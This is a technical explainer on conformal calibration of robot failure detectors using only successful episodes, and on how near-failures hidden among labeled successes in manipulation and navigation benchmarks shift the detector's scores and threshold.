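# Calibrating robot failure detectors when successful episodes hide near-failures

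## How a robot failure detector is calibrated on successful episodes

A robot failure detector is a program that monitors a robot at work and raises an alarm when the robot appears to be failing or about to fail. At each moment, the detector computes a score that rises as the situation looks less like normal operation. When the score passes a threshold, the alarm goes off, and a person or a backup controller can stop the robot. Calibration is the choice of that threshold. Setting it too low interrupts work that was going well, while setting it too high lets failures pass unnoticed. Many recent detectors use a threshold computed from successful runs alone with conformal prediction, a statistical method that keeps alarms on successful runs rare. The threshold therefore depends on which runs count as successes, and these usually include runs that reached the goal after narrowly avoiding a collision.

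### The policy, the episode and the score

The robots run learned policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images and joint positions into movement commands. Imitation learning trains a policy on recorded human demonstrations. Current policies typically generate a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few, and then plan again from a new observation. An episode, or rollout, is one complete run on a task.

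One example is the Square task from Robomimic, an open-source collection of simulated manipulation problems, in which a robot arm has to pick up a square nut and place it on a peg. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used this task among others to test a detector named FAIL-Detect, with a policy that succeeded in about 90% of 1,000 episodes. Even on this simple task, the policy failed in several ways. The nut slipped out of the gripper early or late, came to rest on the peg at a tilt, or never left the table.

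After the episodes are run, a success check sorts them into successes and failures. For the Square task, the natural check is whether the nut sits on the peg at the end. In PushT, a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a marked outline. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) counted a PushT episode as successful if the block covered at least 90% of the goal area. Any episode that passes the check is labeled a success, regardless of what happened earlier in it.

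The score needs no such check, because the detector computes it while the episode is still running. FAIL-Detect's best score comes from a second network, which learns from successful demonstrations to map observations onto random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. A new observation's score is the squared length of the noise vector the network maps it to. Familiar observations map to typical noise vectors, while unfamiliar ones map to longer vectors and so score higher. On the Square task, the score jumped when the gripper lost its hold on the nut.

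### Why developers calibrate on successes alone

Failures are hard to collect. Römer and colleagues point out that provoking them can endanger the robot and anything near it, and someone also has to label the results. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier project in which a robot that reset itself to gather failures needed about 2,000 trajectories, or roughly two hours of running. That is tolerable for one task, but less so if it has to be repeated for every new task and every retrained policy.

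The more important reason to calibrate on successes rather than failures is that the next failure may be of a new kind. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, tested their detector on twenty kinds of failure across four tasks, including a dropped needle, blood on the lens and a frozen camera, and even that list is incomplete. A threshold set to separate successes from known failures may be wrong for new ones. A working policy, by contrast, produces successful episodes in the normal course of its work.

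Failure data are still useful. In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) trained failure predictors on both successful and failed runs and obtained guaranteed bounds on false alarms and on misses. Their method requires environments in which developers can let the policy fail, and the bounds apply to new environments from the same distribution.

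### From scores to a threshold

With successes only, the procedure is short.

1. Run the policy until n episodes have passed the success check. These form the calibration set, and they should have played no part in training the score.
2. For each episode, keep only the largest score it reached at any step.
3. Choose α, the tolerated probability of an alarm on a new labeled success, and sort the n maxima from smallest to largest.
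4. Set the threshold at the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest of them, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
5. In operation, raise an alarm as soon as the score exceeds the threshold.

An episode may have hundreds of timesteps, and a false alarm could occur at any of them. Step 2 accounts for this by using the episode's maximum score. The detector raises an alarm at some point in the episode exactly when that maximum exceeds the threshold, so one comparison covers the whole episode.

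It is often easier to count from the top. The k-th smallest of n numbers is the (n+1−k)-th largest, so the threshold is the j-th largest calibration score, with

j = ⌊α(n+1)⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 100 successful Square episodes and α = 0.05, α(n+1) is 5.05 and the threshold is the fifth-largest maximum. Only a handful of the highest-scoring successes decide where the threshold falls.

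The same rule has a second form, which statisticians prefer. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, define the conformal p-value of a new episode with maximum score s as

p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s) / (n+1).

A small p means that few successes scored as high as the new episode. Raising an alarm when p ≤ α is the same as raising one when s exceeds the threshold, because p ≤ α when at most j−1 calibration scores are at least s, which happens exactly when the j-th largest score is below s.

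### Why the false-alarm bound holds

The guarantee is that a new labeled success triggers an alarm with probability at most α. Its proof uses nothing but ranks.

The new episode's maximum and the n calibration scores make n+1 numbers in all. A number ranks high if at most j of the n+1, including itself, are at least as large as it. By the p-value rule, the new episode triggers an alarm exactly when its maximum ranks high. At most j of the n+1 numbers can rank high, because all of those that do are at least as large as the smallest of them, and at most j numbers are that large.

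Suppose the n+1 scores are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not change when the episodes are reordered. Then each score has the same probability of ranking high. These n+1 equal probabilities add up to the expected number of high-ranking scores, which is at most j, so each probability is at most j/(n+1), which is at most α. If ties never occur, exactly j scores rank high, and the probability of a false alarm is exactly j/(n+1), which is less than 1/(n+1) below α.

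The bound holds regardless of the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the score, so even a detector that drew its scores at random would satisfy it.

The calibration guarantee relies on exchangeability. Independent episodes are exchangeable if they use the same policy, task and success check, and their starting conditions are drawn in the same way. Successive moments within an episode are not, because each resembles the one before. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) note in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* that using only the maximum score from each trajectory avoids this problem, since only whole trajectories then need to be exchangeable. They also warn that worn hardware, drifting sensors or a change in operators' behavior undermines the guarantee after deployment.

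Human demonstrations are a poor substitute for the policy's own successes when calibrating a failure detector. Huang and colleagues found that the policy's scores were less spread out than those from demonstrations, with medians 2.2 to 8.4% lower, so a threshold set on demonstrations would not have fit the policy's scores.

The results of Römer and colleagues suggest how much violating the proof's assumptions can raise the false-alarm rate. With constant thresholds and α between 1% and 10%, their detector raised alarms on about 13% of labeled successes. Many of their test episodes took place under altered conditions, such as resized blocks, that were absent from the calibration set. They also trained one of their scores on the calibration episodes, a shortcut they acknowledge the proof does not allow. Either departure could have pushed the false-alarm rate above α.

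### Nineteen episodes, and why not eighteen

Huang and colleagues built their detector, FoMo-FD, for the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical robot. Its score measures how poorly the current camera image fits a learned model of normal motion, given the preceding images and the commands sent to the instruments. For each of four tasks (picking up a needle, placing a ring over a post, retracting tissue, and inserting a shunt), they collected n = 19 successful episodes and set α = 0.05. Then α(n+1) = 0.05 × 20 = 1, so j = 1, the threshold is the largest of the 19 maxima, and the bound is exactly 1/20.

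The detectors for the wrist camera and the fixed camera were calibrated separately, and the 5% limit on false alarms applies to each. A combined detector that raised an alarm when either one did would be guaranteed only a 10% limit, the sum of the two. On new episodes, the wrist camera's detector caught 95.6% of 320 failures and raised false alarms on 2 of 80 labeled successes.

At α = 0.05, calibration requires at least 19 successful episodes. With 18, the threshold would have to be the ⌈0.95 × 19⌉-th smallest score, which is the 19th, but there are only 18 scores. Only an infinite threshold keeps the guarantee in that case, and the detector then never raises an alarm. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) points out that the p-value can never fall below 1/(n+1), which for 18 episodes is about 0.053 and so still above 0.05. In general, n must be at least 1/α − 1, which is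 9 episodes for α = 0.10, 99 for α = 0.01 and 999 for α = 0.001.

From the minimum of 19 episodes up to 38, the threshold is the largest score, so adding episodes can raise it but not lower it. Over this range, the average false-alarm rate on labeled successes falls from 5% to 1/39, or 2.6%. At 39 episodes, the threshold becomes the second-largest score and the average rate returns to 5%.

Experiments on physical robots often use fewer successful episodes than their chosen α requires. Xu and colleagues set the width of FAIL-Detect's threshold band from as few as 12 successes at α = 0.05, but even the largest of 12 values supports a bound no tighter than 1/13, or 7.7%. They noticed that changing α had little effect on the real robots, because with so few episodes the small values of α all select the same calibration score. Römer and colleagues used 10 successes for each real task and averaged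 their results over ten levels of α from 1% to 10%. For a constant threshold, the rank formula gives a finite value only at 10%. Software will still return a 95% sample quantile of ten numbers, but using it as the threshold does not guarantee the 5% bound.

### What one calibration set delivers

The false-alarm rate is at most α on average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new episode. But developers draw the calibration set only once, so their detector has a fixed false-alarm rate over labeled successes, which may be above or below α, for example 12% or 1%.

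For 19 episodes the spread is easy to work out, if the scores are independent and free of ties. Consider the region of high scores that a fraction x of all labeled successes reach. The detector's false-alarm rate exceeds x exactly when the threshold lies below that region, which requires all 19 calibration scores to miss it. Each misses with probability 1−x, so

P(false-alarm rate > x) = (1−x)^19.

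This is the Beta(1, 19) distribution, which has a mean of 1/20, or 5%. Its median is 3.6%, so a typical detector does better than the promised 5%. But the rate exceeds 5% with probability 0.38 and 10% with probability 0.14, and one calibration set in twenty leads to a rate above 14.6%.

For other sizes, the distribution is Beta(j, n+1−j). *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives the equivalent distribution for coverage, the share of normal cases below the threshold. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) adds that when ties are allowed, this distribution still bounds coverage from below, so ties do not make false alarms more frequent. At α = 0.05, the distribution gives the following results.

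| Calibration episodes n | Threshold | Mean false-alarm rate over labeled successes | Standard deviation | Chance that the rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | largest score | 5% | 4.8 points | 14% |
| 39 | 2nd largest | 5% | 3.4 points | 9% |
| 99 | 5th largest | 5% | 2.2 points | 2.5% |
| 499 | 25th largest | 5% | 1.0 point | below 0.1% |

The surgical detector needs a separate threshold for each of its four tasks. If the four calibration sets are independent, the chance that at least one task has a false-alarm rate above 10% is about 44%, even with a single camera. Huang and colleagues tested on 20 successes per task, which is too few to detect this reliably, because a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 10% raises no alarms on 20 successes 12% of the time.

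Developers who want assurance about their particular detector can set a higher threshold. With 59 successful episodes, using the largest score as the threshold keeps the false-alarm rate below 5% for at least 95% of calibration sets, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. The standard method would use the third-largest score, which is lower and misses fewer failures. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* reports the same tradeoff in its simulations, where methods with guarantees for the given calibration set detected fewer outliers on average.

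### The recipe in recent detectors

The detectors differ mostly in the score. FAIL-Detect uses learned scores with a threshold that varies over the episode. FIPER, the detector of Römer and colleagues, calibrates two scores, one for unfamiliar observations and one for disorder among the actions the policy proposes, and raises an alarm only when both exceed their thresholds. The bound on false alarms still holds because a joint alarm can't occur more often than either alarm alone. Ward and colleagues study two-armed robots that handle cables in data centers. Their score is the uncertainty of a model that predicts the next camera images, smoothed over time and reduced to its maximum for each trajectory.

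Calibration on successful episodes can also be used with vision-language-action models, which are policies that also take written instructions. Huang and colleagues note that SAFE, a detector that reads the internal features of such models, needs failed episodes to train its score. Its threshold can still be based on successes, because the rank argument holds however the score was produced, provided the calibration episodes were not used to train it. Calibration on successes does not bound the miss rate, the probability that a failing episode ends without an alarm, in any of these designs.

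## What a success label can hide, and how often

Two episodes can look very different on video and still pass the same success check. A near-failure is a labeled success that came close to failing or broke a stated safety condition along the way. Every other labeled success is a clean success. The contamination rate, ε, is the share of labeled successes that are near-failures. The detector's threshold comes from the few highest scores in the calibration set, so even a small ε can affect it.

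### Four episodes with the same label

A robot arm carrying a mug to a tray might let the mug slip in its gripper, or almost hit a glass, and then correct itself within a second. A single high score during that second is enough to raise the episode's maximum. When the nut slipped, FAIL-Detect's score jumped, and that jump would have stayed in the maximum even if the robot had then picked the nut up again. A detector that smooths its score over time would shrink such a jump.

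In another episode, the mug reaches the tray, but on the way the arm presses hard into the table edge, pushes a bowl aside, or tilts the mug far enough to spill. The effect on the score depends on the detector's inputs. A camera-based score may change when the bowl is moved, since the bowl stays out of place for the rest of the episode, but it may not reflect the force at all, because pressing hard and pressing gently can look the same on camera.

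The arm might also miss the handle four times and grasp it on the fifth try, more by luck than skill. Even if no single moment looks strange, a longer episode gives the detector's score more chances to reach a high value, and a score based on disorder among the policy's proposed actions could stay high while the robot hesitates.

Finally, the check can be wrong. If it tests only whether the mug is above the tray in the last frame, it will pass an episode in which the gripper never let go. That episode is a mislabeled failure, which is worse than a near-failure, and it can score as high as any other failure. One or two such episodes could raise the threshold to the level of the failures the detector should catch.

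These are expectations based on how the scores work. Recent benchmarks have measured how often some of these episodes occur, mostly the unsafe ones.

### Turning a safety condition into a number

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed counts. It uses two existing simulated benchmarks for vision-language-action models: LIBERO, where a robot arm works at a table, and RoboCasa-365, where a mobile robot with an arm works in a kitchen. It records forces, positions and torques while the policies run, and scores safety afterwards. It keeps the original tasks and success checks, so any failure that those checks mislabel still counts as a success.

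The benchmark has eight kinds of safety condition. Three of them cap contact force at 200 newtons (N): between the arm and furniture, between the held object and furniture, and across all recorded contacts. The others are as follows:

- a bystander object, meaning one the task does not involve, moves less than 5 mm;
- a held object tilts less than 15° while the robot carries it;
- a held object slips down less than 2 cm while the gripper touches it;
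- no joint's torque reaches 87 newton-metres;
- the arm does not touch itself.

Fan and colleagues write each condition as a clause in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for statements about how a measured quantity behaves over time. With F(t) for the largest contact force at time t and T for the end of the episode, the force ceiling is

G[0,T] (F(t) < 200 N),

where G means "always". The clause has a robustness margin, which shows how far the episode stayed from breaking it, or how badly it broke it. At each moment the margin is 200 − F(t), and the episode's margin ρ is the smallest of these values:

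ρ = 200 − (the largest F(t) in the episode).

With a force limit of 200 N, an episode that peaks at 140 N has a margin of +60 N. Peaks of 201 N and 500 N give margins of −1 N and −300 N, and a negative margin means the episode violated the limit. The margin and a detector's maximum score both depend on the worst moment of an episode, but they measure different things.

The tilt clause requires a tilt below 15° whenever the robot is carrying the object. Some clauses don't apply to every task. For example, putting a wine bottle into a rack requires a tilt of about 60°, so a set of rules switches the tilt clause off for that task. Each task has between three and seven active clauses, and an episode is unsafe if any of them has a negative margin.

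The sign of a margin means the same thing for every clause, but its size does not, because newtons and degrees have no common scale. Fan and colleagues therefore convert each violation to a depth between 0 and 1:

d = min(1, max(0, −ρ) / Δ),

where Δ is the distance from the threshold to a value fixed in advance as clearly severe. For the force ceiling the severe value is 400 N, so Δ is 200 N. A peak of 201 N has a depth of 0.005, a peak of 300 N has a depth of 0.5, and anything from 400 N up has a depth of 1. Self-collision has no natural scale and always gets 1. An episode takes the depth of its worst clause, and the average over all episodes, with safe ones counted as 0, is the Violation Severity Index.

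Their success-but-unsafe rate is the share of *all* episodes that succeed and violate a clause. Calibration needs the share of successful episodes that violate a clause, which is the success-but-unsafe rate divided by the success rate. This ratio is ε if near-failure means a violation of these clauses.

### How often successes are unsafe

On LIBERO, Fan and colleagues ran 18 policies for 800 episodes each. Fifteen of the policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, yet 18–28% of their episodes, counting failed ones, were unsafe. Dividing the published rates gives an ε of about 17% to 25% across those fifteen policies, so a calibration set of 100 successes would contain roughly 17 to 25 unsafe ones.

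Violations were more common among successes on the kitchen tasks. Nine policies ran 900 episodes each on RoboCasa-365, and 38–56% of their successes violated at least one clause. The successes of more capable policies were no safer. Among five policies with the same starting conditions, the success rate ranged from 43% to 82%, while the unsafe share of successes stayed between 45.5% and 47.5%.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The policy π0.5 completed every episode in which it had to put groceries into a basket, and only 2% of those successes were unsafe. On another LIBERO suite, which includes opening drawers and turning on a stove, 32% of its successes were unsafe. An older policy, OpenVLA-7B, picked up a bowl next to a cookie box in 19 of 20 episodes, but only 7 of the 20 were safe, so at least 12 of the 19 successes were unsafe.

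In one kitchen task, moving an item from a drawer to the counter, every success of every policy violated a clause, so a calibration set for that task would have no clean successes. Fan and colleagues found that on 26 of the 58 tasks where at least three policies succeeded, even the safest policy had some unsafe successes. On four of those tasks, more than half of its successes were unsafe. The researchers note that this doesn't prove the violations were unavoidable. The task may require hard contact, or the clause may be too strict for it.

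The types of violation also differ. On the LIBERO suite that varies object positions, displaced bystander objects make up at least three quarters of the violations in every policy's unsafe successes. In the kitchen, most violations are excess force or tilt. No LIBERO episode violated the slip clause, and RoboCasa-365 lacks the signals to check it. The clause applies only while the gripper touches the object, so a clean drop followed by a second grasp may well go uncounted. The rates describe goals reached unsafely and miss most recovered slips and lucky late successes, so the true ε would be higher under a broader definition.

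Excess force usually passes quickly. In a typical violating episode, the longest stretch above the force ceiling is a single control step of 50 milliseconds on LIBERO and four steps in the kitchen. A displaced object tends to stay displaced for 40 steps or more. A detector that receives one camera image per step would therefore have far fewer frames in which to detect excess force than displacement.

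### Where the line falls, and a test on a real arm

The contamination rate depends heavily on the safety thresholds. When Fan and colleagues rescored the same episodes with different thresholds, the average share of successes that were unsafe changed as follows.

| Safety thresholds | LIBERO | RoboCasa-365 |
|---|---|---|
| Default (200 N, 5 mm, 15°, 87 N·m) | 19.6% | 45.9% |
| Force ceiling lowered to 100 N | 37.2% | 71.1% |
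| Force ceiling raised to 500 N | 10.5% | 25.5% |
| Bystander displacement raised to 50 mm | 13.1% | 45.7% |
| Tilt raised to 30° | 18.6% | 41.2% |
| All relaxed (500 N, 50 mm, 30°, 176 N·m) | 2.4% | 19.0% |

So on LIBERO, ε could be 2% or 37% for the same episodes. The 200 N default comes from a technical specification for robots that work beside people, and these scenes contain no people. The simulator also resolves contact only once per step, so brief peak forces are partly an artifact. When Fan and colleagues counted only force violations that lasted at least two steps, the number of force violations fell by 64% on LIBERO and 30% in the kitchen, but 26–46% of kitchen successes remained unsafe.

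The policy rankings were fairly stable under moderate changes of threshold, with an average rank correlation of 0.84. That is reassuring for a leaderboard but less helpful for calibration, which depends on the absolute number of near-failures.

A small hardware pilot suggests that the problem also occurs on real robots. Fan and colleagues trained a policy on 200 demonstrations for the SO-101, a low-cost arm, and had it put each of four packages into a box ten times. It succeeded in 26 of the 40 episodes. In four of the 26, the package slipped or dropped before the intended release but still ended up in the box. In one, a box of butter rotated in the gripper's fingers and still landed in the right place.

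These are the recovered slips that the simulated results lack. But four out of 26 gives only a rough estimate of frequency, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 34%. One author labeled each episode from video, and the arm had no calibrated force sensing, so Fan and colleagues could check only slips and displaced objects. Measuring all the margins on a real robot would take more equipment. They judge that standard hardware provides three of the nine signals directly, five need calibration, and the last, bystander displacement, needs external tracking.

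### Added hazards, provoked violations and navigation

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds danger into its scenes instead of scoring ordinary tasks. Its 66 scenes, built in the RoboTwin simulator, add hazards such as hot cookware, tighten limits on force and clearance, or require steps in a certain order. Each safety condition has a signed margin, as in SafeVLA-Bench, but also a warning zone just inside the limit. An episode in the warning zone adds to a running safety cost even though it has not yet broken the rule.

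They report full results for four policies. The strongest succeeded in 48% of episodes, and 12.5% of its successes were unsafe. The weakest succeeded in 32%, and 37.5% of its successes were unsafe. The other two policies fell in between. Policies that succeeded more often also had a smaller share of unsafe successes, unlike in the RoboCasa-365 kitchens.

Lyu and colleagues identify near-collisions by counting the time steps an episode spends in the warning zone or beyond it. The count separates two kinds of path that both reach the goal without breaking a rule. One detours early around the hazard, while the other repeatedly skims the boundary, which they call lucky success. In one example, a robot lifted a pot successfully but spent about 62% of the episode in some zone of risk. It was near or past a spatial boundary for 60% of the time and too close to heat for 40%, though it never crossed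 the heat limit itself. Their totals count episodes that only skim the boundary as safe successes, so the 12.5–37.5% excludes them.

*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to cause violations. It first runs a policy on an ordinary LIBERO scene and records where the gripper travels and grasps. It then places a risky object, such as a knife or a wine bottle, in that region. If the intended violation doesn't occur, it moves the object toward the nearest relevant point on the arm's path and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

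The violation occurred in 64.9% of episodes for OpenVLA, the least susceptible of six policies and the weakest on ordinary scenes, and in 95.5% for the most susceptible. Zhang and colleagues suggest that policies that follow instructions better may also be easier to lead into danger, although a policy that often fails to reach the object has fewer chances to hit anything. They repeated the test on physical arms that completed the ordinary tasks more than 90% of the time. With a knife on the target object or cups in the way, unsafe behavior occurred in over 80% of trials. These rates measure how easily someone can provoke a violation, so they are little help in estimating how often one would appear in a calibration set.

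Success labels can hide collisions in mobile robots too. Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, introduced VLN-SAFE, a benchmark for simulated agents that follow written directions through a building. An agent succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the goal. Pham and colleagues ran six published agents on 1,839 episodes and recorded a collision whenever the simulator shortened a forward step to keep the agent inside the walkable area. Between 38.5% and 56.8% of successes contained at least one collision.

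Those numbers come from the usual simulator setting, in which an agent that hits a wall slides along it. Pham and colleagues also ran the agents on the same episodes with sliding switched off, so a blocked agent stayed in place. Success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, so many of the original successes had evidently depended on sliding past obstacles.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

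It would be convenient to average all this into one typical contamination rate, but the studies counted different things.

| Study | Scenes | What counts as unsafe | Rate | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, LIBERO | ordinary tabletop tasks | any active clause violated | 18–28% | all episodes, 15 policies above 90% success |
| Fan and colleagues, RoboCasa-365 | ordinary kitchen tasks | any active clause violated | 38–56% | successes, 9 policies |
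| Lyu and colleagues | 66 scenes with added hazards | a hard safety limit crossed | 12.5–37.5% | successes, 4 policies |
| Zhang and colleagues | scenes adjusted to cause a violation | the targeted violation occurs | 64.9–95.5% | all episodes, 6 policies |
| Pham and colleagues | navigation in buildings | one shortened forward step | 38.5–56.8% | successes, 6 agents |

Even with the same denominator, the rates would not be directly comparable, because the studies define unsafe behavior differently. A brush against a wall makes a navigation episode unsafe, while a robot arm can press on a table with 199 N and pass. Three of the studies test the model OpenVLA-OFT, each in a version suited to that study. About 18.5% of its successes were unsafe on ordinary LIBERO tasks and 12.5% in the scenes with added hazards, while the provoked violations occurred in 90.5% of its episodes.

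A developer needs the contamination rate for their own robot's policy, task and safety conditions. The published figures justify expecting that rate to be well above zero. They also make it unwise to assume 1% or 2% without checking, unless the safety conditions are very loose.

### Should a recovery count as normal?

Suppose a calibration set of 100 successes includes eight in which the object slipped and the robot caught it again. Whether those eight belong in the set depends on what the alarm is for.

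If the alarm is meant to predict task failure, successful episodes with near-failures belong in the calibration set. Recovering from a slip is part of what a good policy does, and an alarm during a recovery interrupts work that was going to succeed. If nine slips in ten ended well, a detector that reacted to every slip would stop the robot nine times for each failure it caught, and operators would soon learn to ignore it. The false-alarm guarantee also covers new labeled successes only if the calibration set represents all of them, including recoveries. Finally, excluding every episode that breaks a safety clause would leave nothing to calibrate on for the drawer task in RoboCasa-365.

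One reason to leave near-failures out of the calibration data is that an episode can cause harm and still count as a success. A robot might spill a mug on the way to the tray and still pass the success check. If the alarm is meant to catch danger, treating such episodes as normal makes the detector less likely to flag them. A recovery may also depend more on forgiving conditions than on skill, as became clear when the navigation agents could no longer slide along walls.

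A robot does not always have to act unsafely to complete a task. Fan and colleagues ran π0.5 eight times from each of 200 starting states and obtained 202 unsafe successes. For 170 of these, at least one other run from the same starting state succeeded safely.

A detector can be calibrated on all labeled successes so that it raises alarms on at most 5% of them. If 46% of those successes are unsafe, as in the RoboCasa-365 average, the detector can raise alarms on at most 5/46, or about 11%, of the unsafe ones. This limit applies even if the detector's score ranks every unsafe success above every safe one.

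Both arguments are sound, but they concern different alarms. The detectors in the previous section predict failure and count any alarm on a labeled success as an error, so they treat a competent recovery as normal. Whether to do so is harder to decide for a robot that shares a room with people, where an unnecessary stop does little harm and a hard impact may do a great deal. Developers who want both kinds of alarm can calibrate two detectors separately. The only undisputed case is a failure mislabeled as a success, which belongs in neither calibration set.

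### An unsafe success need not score high

Unsafe successes don't always get the highest detector scores, because many detectors measure how unfamiliar a situation is, and unsafe behavior can be familiar. If a policy pushes the same bowl aside in half of its successes, or learned from demonstrations in which people did so, such a detector won't register the push as unusual. An odd but harmless arm movement can also score high in a clean success.

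The closest evidence comes from the navigation study, in which Pham and colleagues tested which signals predict a collision within the next three actions. Signals from the policy's own outputs, such as how evenly they weighted the available actions, were less informative than the measured distance to obstacles or a record of where the agent had recently been stuck. A policy can thus strongly favor one action just before a collision. These signals are simpler than most failure detectors' scores, so the result is suggestive at best.

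Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence in the other direction. They trained a guard on safe and unsafe episodes to recognize unsafe behavior from a policy's internal features, and set its threshold by a conformal method at α = 0.05. On tasks like those in its training data, the guard cut the rate of provoked violations from 90.9% to 31.4%. So a score can detect unsafe behavior from internal features, at least when it is trained on examples of that behavior, which training only on successes does not provide.

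This evidence does not show how often the few scores that determine the threshold come from near-failures. SafeVLA-Bench and ForesightSafety-VLA report no detector scores, and Zhang and colleagues do not separate their guard's results by whether the task succeeded. Measuring the frequency would require a detector's maximum score and the physical margins for the same successful episodes. The margins are quick to compute once a simulator has recorded the signals. Fan and colleagues rescored 600 stored episodes in 1.3 seconds on one processor core. A developer who also logged the detector's score during the simulator runs could compare the two directly.

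## How near-failures change the detector's score and threshold

Near-failures in the training data can lower the detector's score in the situations that precede a failure. In the calibration set, a near-failure with a high score can raise the threshold. Both effects make it harder to detect a failure that starts out like a near-failure, though they partly offset each other because a near-failure that scores low can't raise the threshold.

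### What each score learns from

FAIL-Detect's learned scores are trained on the same human demonstrations as the policy. Xu and colleagues use the policy's own successes only to set the threshold. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) divides the data in the same way. Its detector for vision-language-action models combines two scores. The feature-distance score compares the policy's internal features, read just before its last layer, with those from the training demonstrations (100 per task on the real robot). The action-consistency score, which requires no training, measures how much the policy's consecutive plans disagree where they overlap.

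FIPER computes its score for unfamiliar observations with two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change. The second is trained to reproduce the first one's outputs on observations from the policy's successful episodes, and the score is the remaining difference between their outputs. Römer and colleagues trained the second network on the same episodes they used for calibration, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. One near-failure among those 10 would be a tenth of both the training data and the calibration data.

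FIPER's other score has no network to train, but its scale depends on the calibration episodes. FIPER samples many action plans for the same observation, sorts them into cells, and computes their entropy, which is high when the plans scatter over many cells. The width of a cell is a fixed fraction of the range of actions in the calibration set. If the arm lunges during one recovery and doubles that range in one direction, the cells become twice as wide in that direction. Scattered plans then fall into fewer cells, and the entropy can drop by up to about one bit for each planned step.

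Demonstrations can contain near-failures too. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, a person pulled a towel out of place while two robot arms were folding it. The policy sometimes recovered, and the researchers note that some of the training demonstrations included such recoveries. Those demonstrations help the policy learn to recover, but a score fitted to them will also rate a displaced towel as normal. This is appropriate for an alarm meant to predict task failure, unless many failures pass through the same state.

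### Why training on near-failures lowers their scores

The feature-distance score makes this effect easy to calculate. It is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of features lies from the training average, relative to the spread of the training data in each direction. Take a direction in which ordinary features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that a slipping object shifts them by d. If slips make up a share q of the training observations, the training mean moves to qd and the variance grows to 1 + q(1−q)d². A slip then contributes

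(1−q)²d² / (1 + q(1−q)d²)

to the score. With clean training data it would have contributed d².

For d = 10, the contribution falls from 100 to about 16 when q is 5%, and to about 4 when q is 20%. Making the slips more extreme raises the contribution only a little, because it also widens the spread that the score uses to scale deviations. However large d becomes, the contribution stays below (1−q)/q, which is 19 when q is 5%. Statisticians call this effect masking, where outliers inflate a sample's estimated spread and so become harder to detect.

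A smaller contribution is hard to detect because the score adds up contributions from many directions. VLA-FAIL's features have 1,024 dimensions. If these varied independently and followed bell curves, ordinary observations would score about 1,024 on average, with a standard deviation of 45. A slip that adds 100 to the score would be noticeable, but one that adds 16 would be hidden by ordinary variation. Real features are not independent, so these numbers are only an illustration.

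Because q is the share of observations, not episodes, the duration of a disturbance matters. If 5% of demonstrations contain a slip that lasts a twentieth of the episode, q is 0.25%, and a slip with d = 10 still contributes about 80 to the score. But if the arm knocks a bowl aside halfway through the episode in 10% of demonstrations, the bowl is out of place in 5% of all observations. Brief slips in the training data should therefore do little harm to this score, while lasting changes to the scene should do much more.

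Other scores have no such formula, and some may be more sensitive. FIPER's network is trained for 250 passes over a small training set, which may be enough for it to learn even a single brief recovery. Xu et al. and Römer et al. also tested a method that groups training observations into 64 clusters and scores a new observation by its distance to the nearest cluster center. A recovery that appears often enough in the training data could get its own center, and similar states would then score close to zero.

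FIPER trains and calibrates on the same episodes, so a near-failure in the calibration set gets a lower score than it would if the network had never seen it. This makes it less likely to raise the threshold. A new failure that resembles the near-failure may also get a low score. A new recovery of a different kind doesn't have its score lowered in this way and may set off a false alarm.

The direction of the effect is clear, but its size on real robots is still unclear. None of these three studies trained the same score with and without near-failures, though that comparison would be fairly simple to run in simulation.

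### How many near-failures it takes to set the threshold

A near-failure in the calibration set raises the threshold only if it scores higher than most clean successes. Xu and colleagues found some evidence that rough successes do. In one task, they gave the robot a green towel when its training data contained only white and gray ones. In another, they started with a crumpled towel and a spatula beside it. When the robot succeeded anyway, it was often slow or jerky, and the scores were higher than in ordinary successes. When the threshold was set from ordinary successes, most scoring methods performed worse, and some raised alarms on nearly every success. Xu and colleagues suggest that such episodes should perhaps count as failures. But the unfamiliar objects may have raised the scores by themselves, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of rough motion.

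A constant threshold is the j-th largest of the n calibration scores, with j = ⌊α(n+1)⌋. If near-failures outscore every clean success, each one moves the threshold up one place among the clean scores, and once there are j of them, the threshold is itself a near-failure's score. At α = 0.05, this takes one near-failure when n = 19 and ten when n = 200.

If the contamination rate is ε, the probability of at least one near-failure among 19 independent successes is 1 − (1−ε)^19. This is 62% when ε is 5% and 99% when ε is 20%. The table gives the probability that a calibration set contains at least j near-failures, with α = 0.05 throughout.

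| Calibration episodes n | Near-failures needed j | ε = 2% | ε = 5% | ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 32% | 62% | 99% |
| 38 | 1 | 54% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 39 | 2 | 18% | 59% | 99.8% |
| 200 | 10 | 0.7% | 55% | over 99.9% |

Between 19 and 38 episodes, the threshold stays at the largest score. Collecting more data in this range makes the problem worse because each additional episode could be a near-failure, and the risk doesn't drop until the 39th episode.

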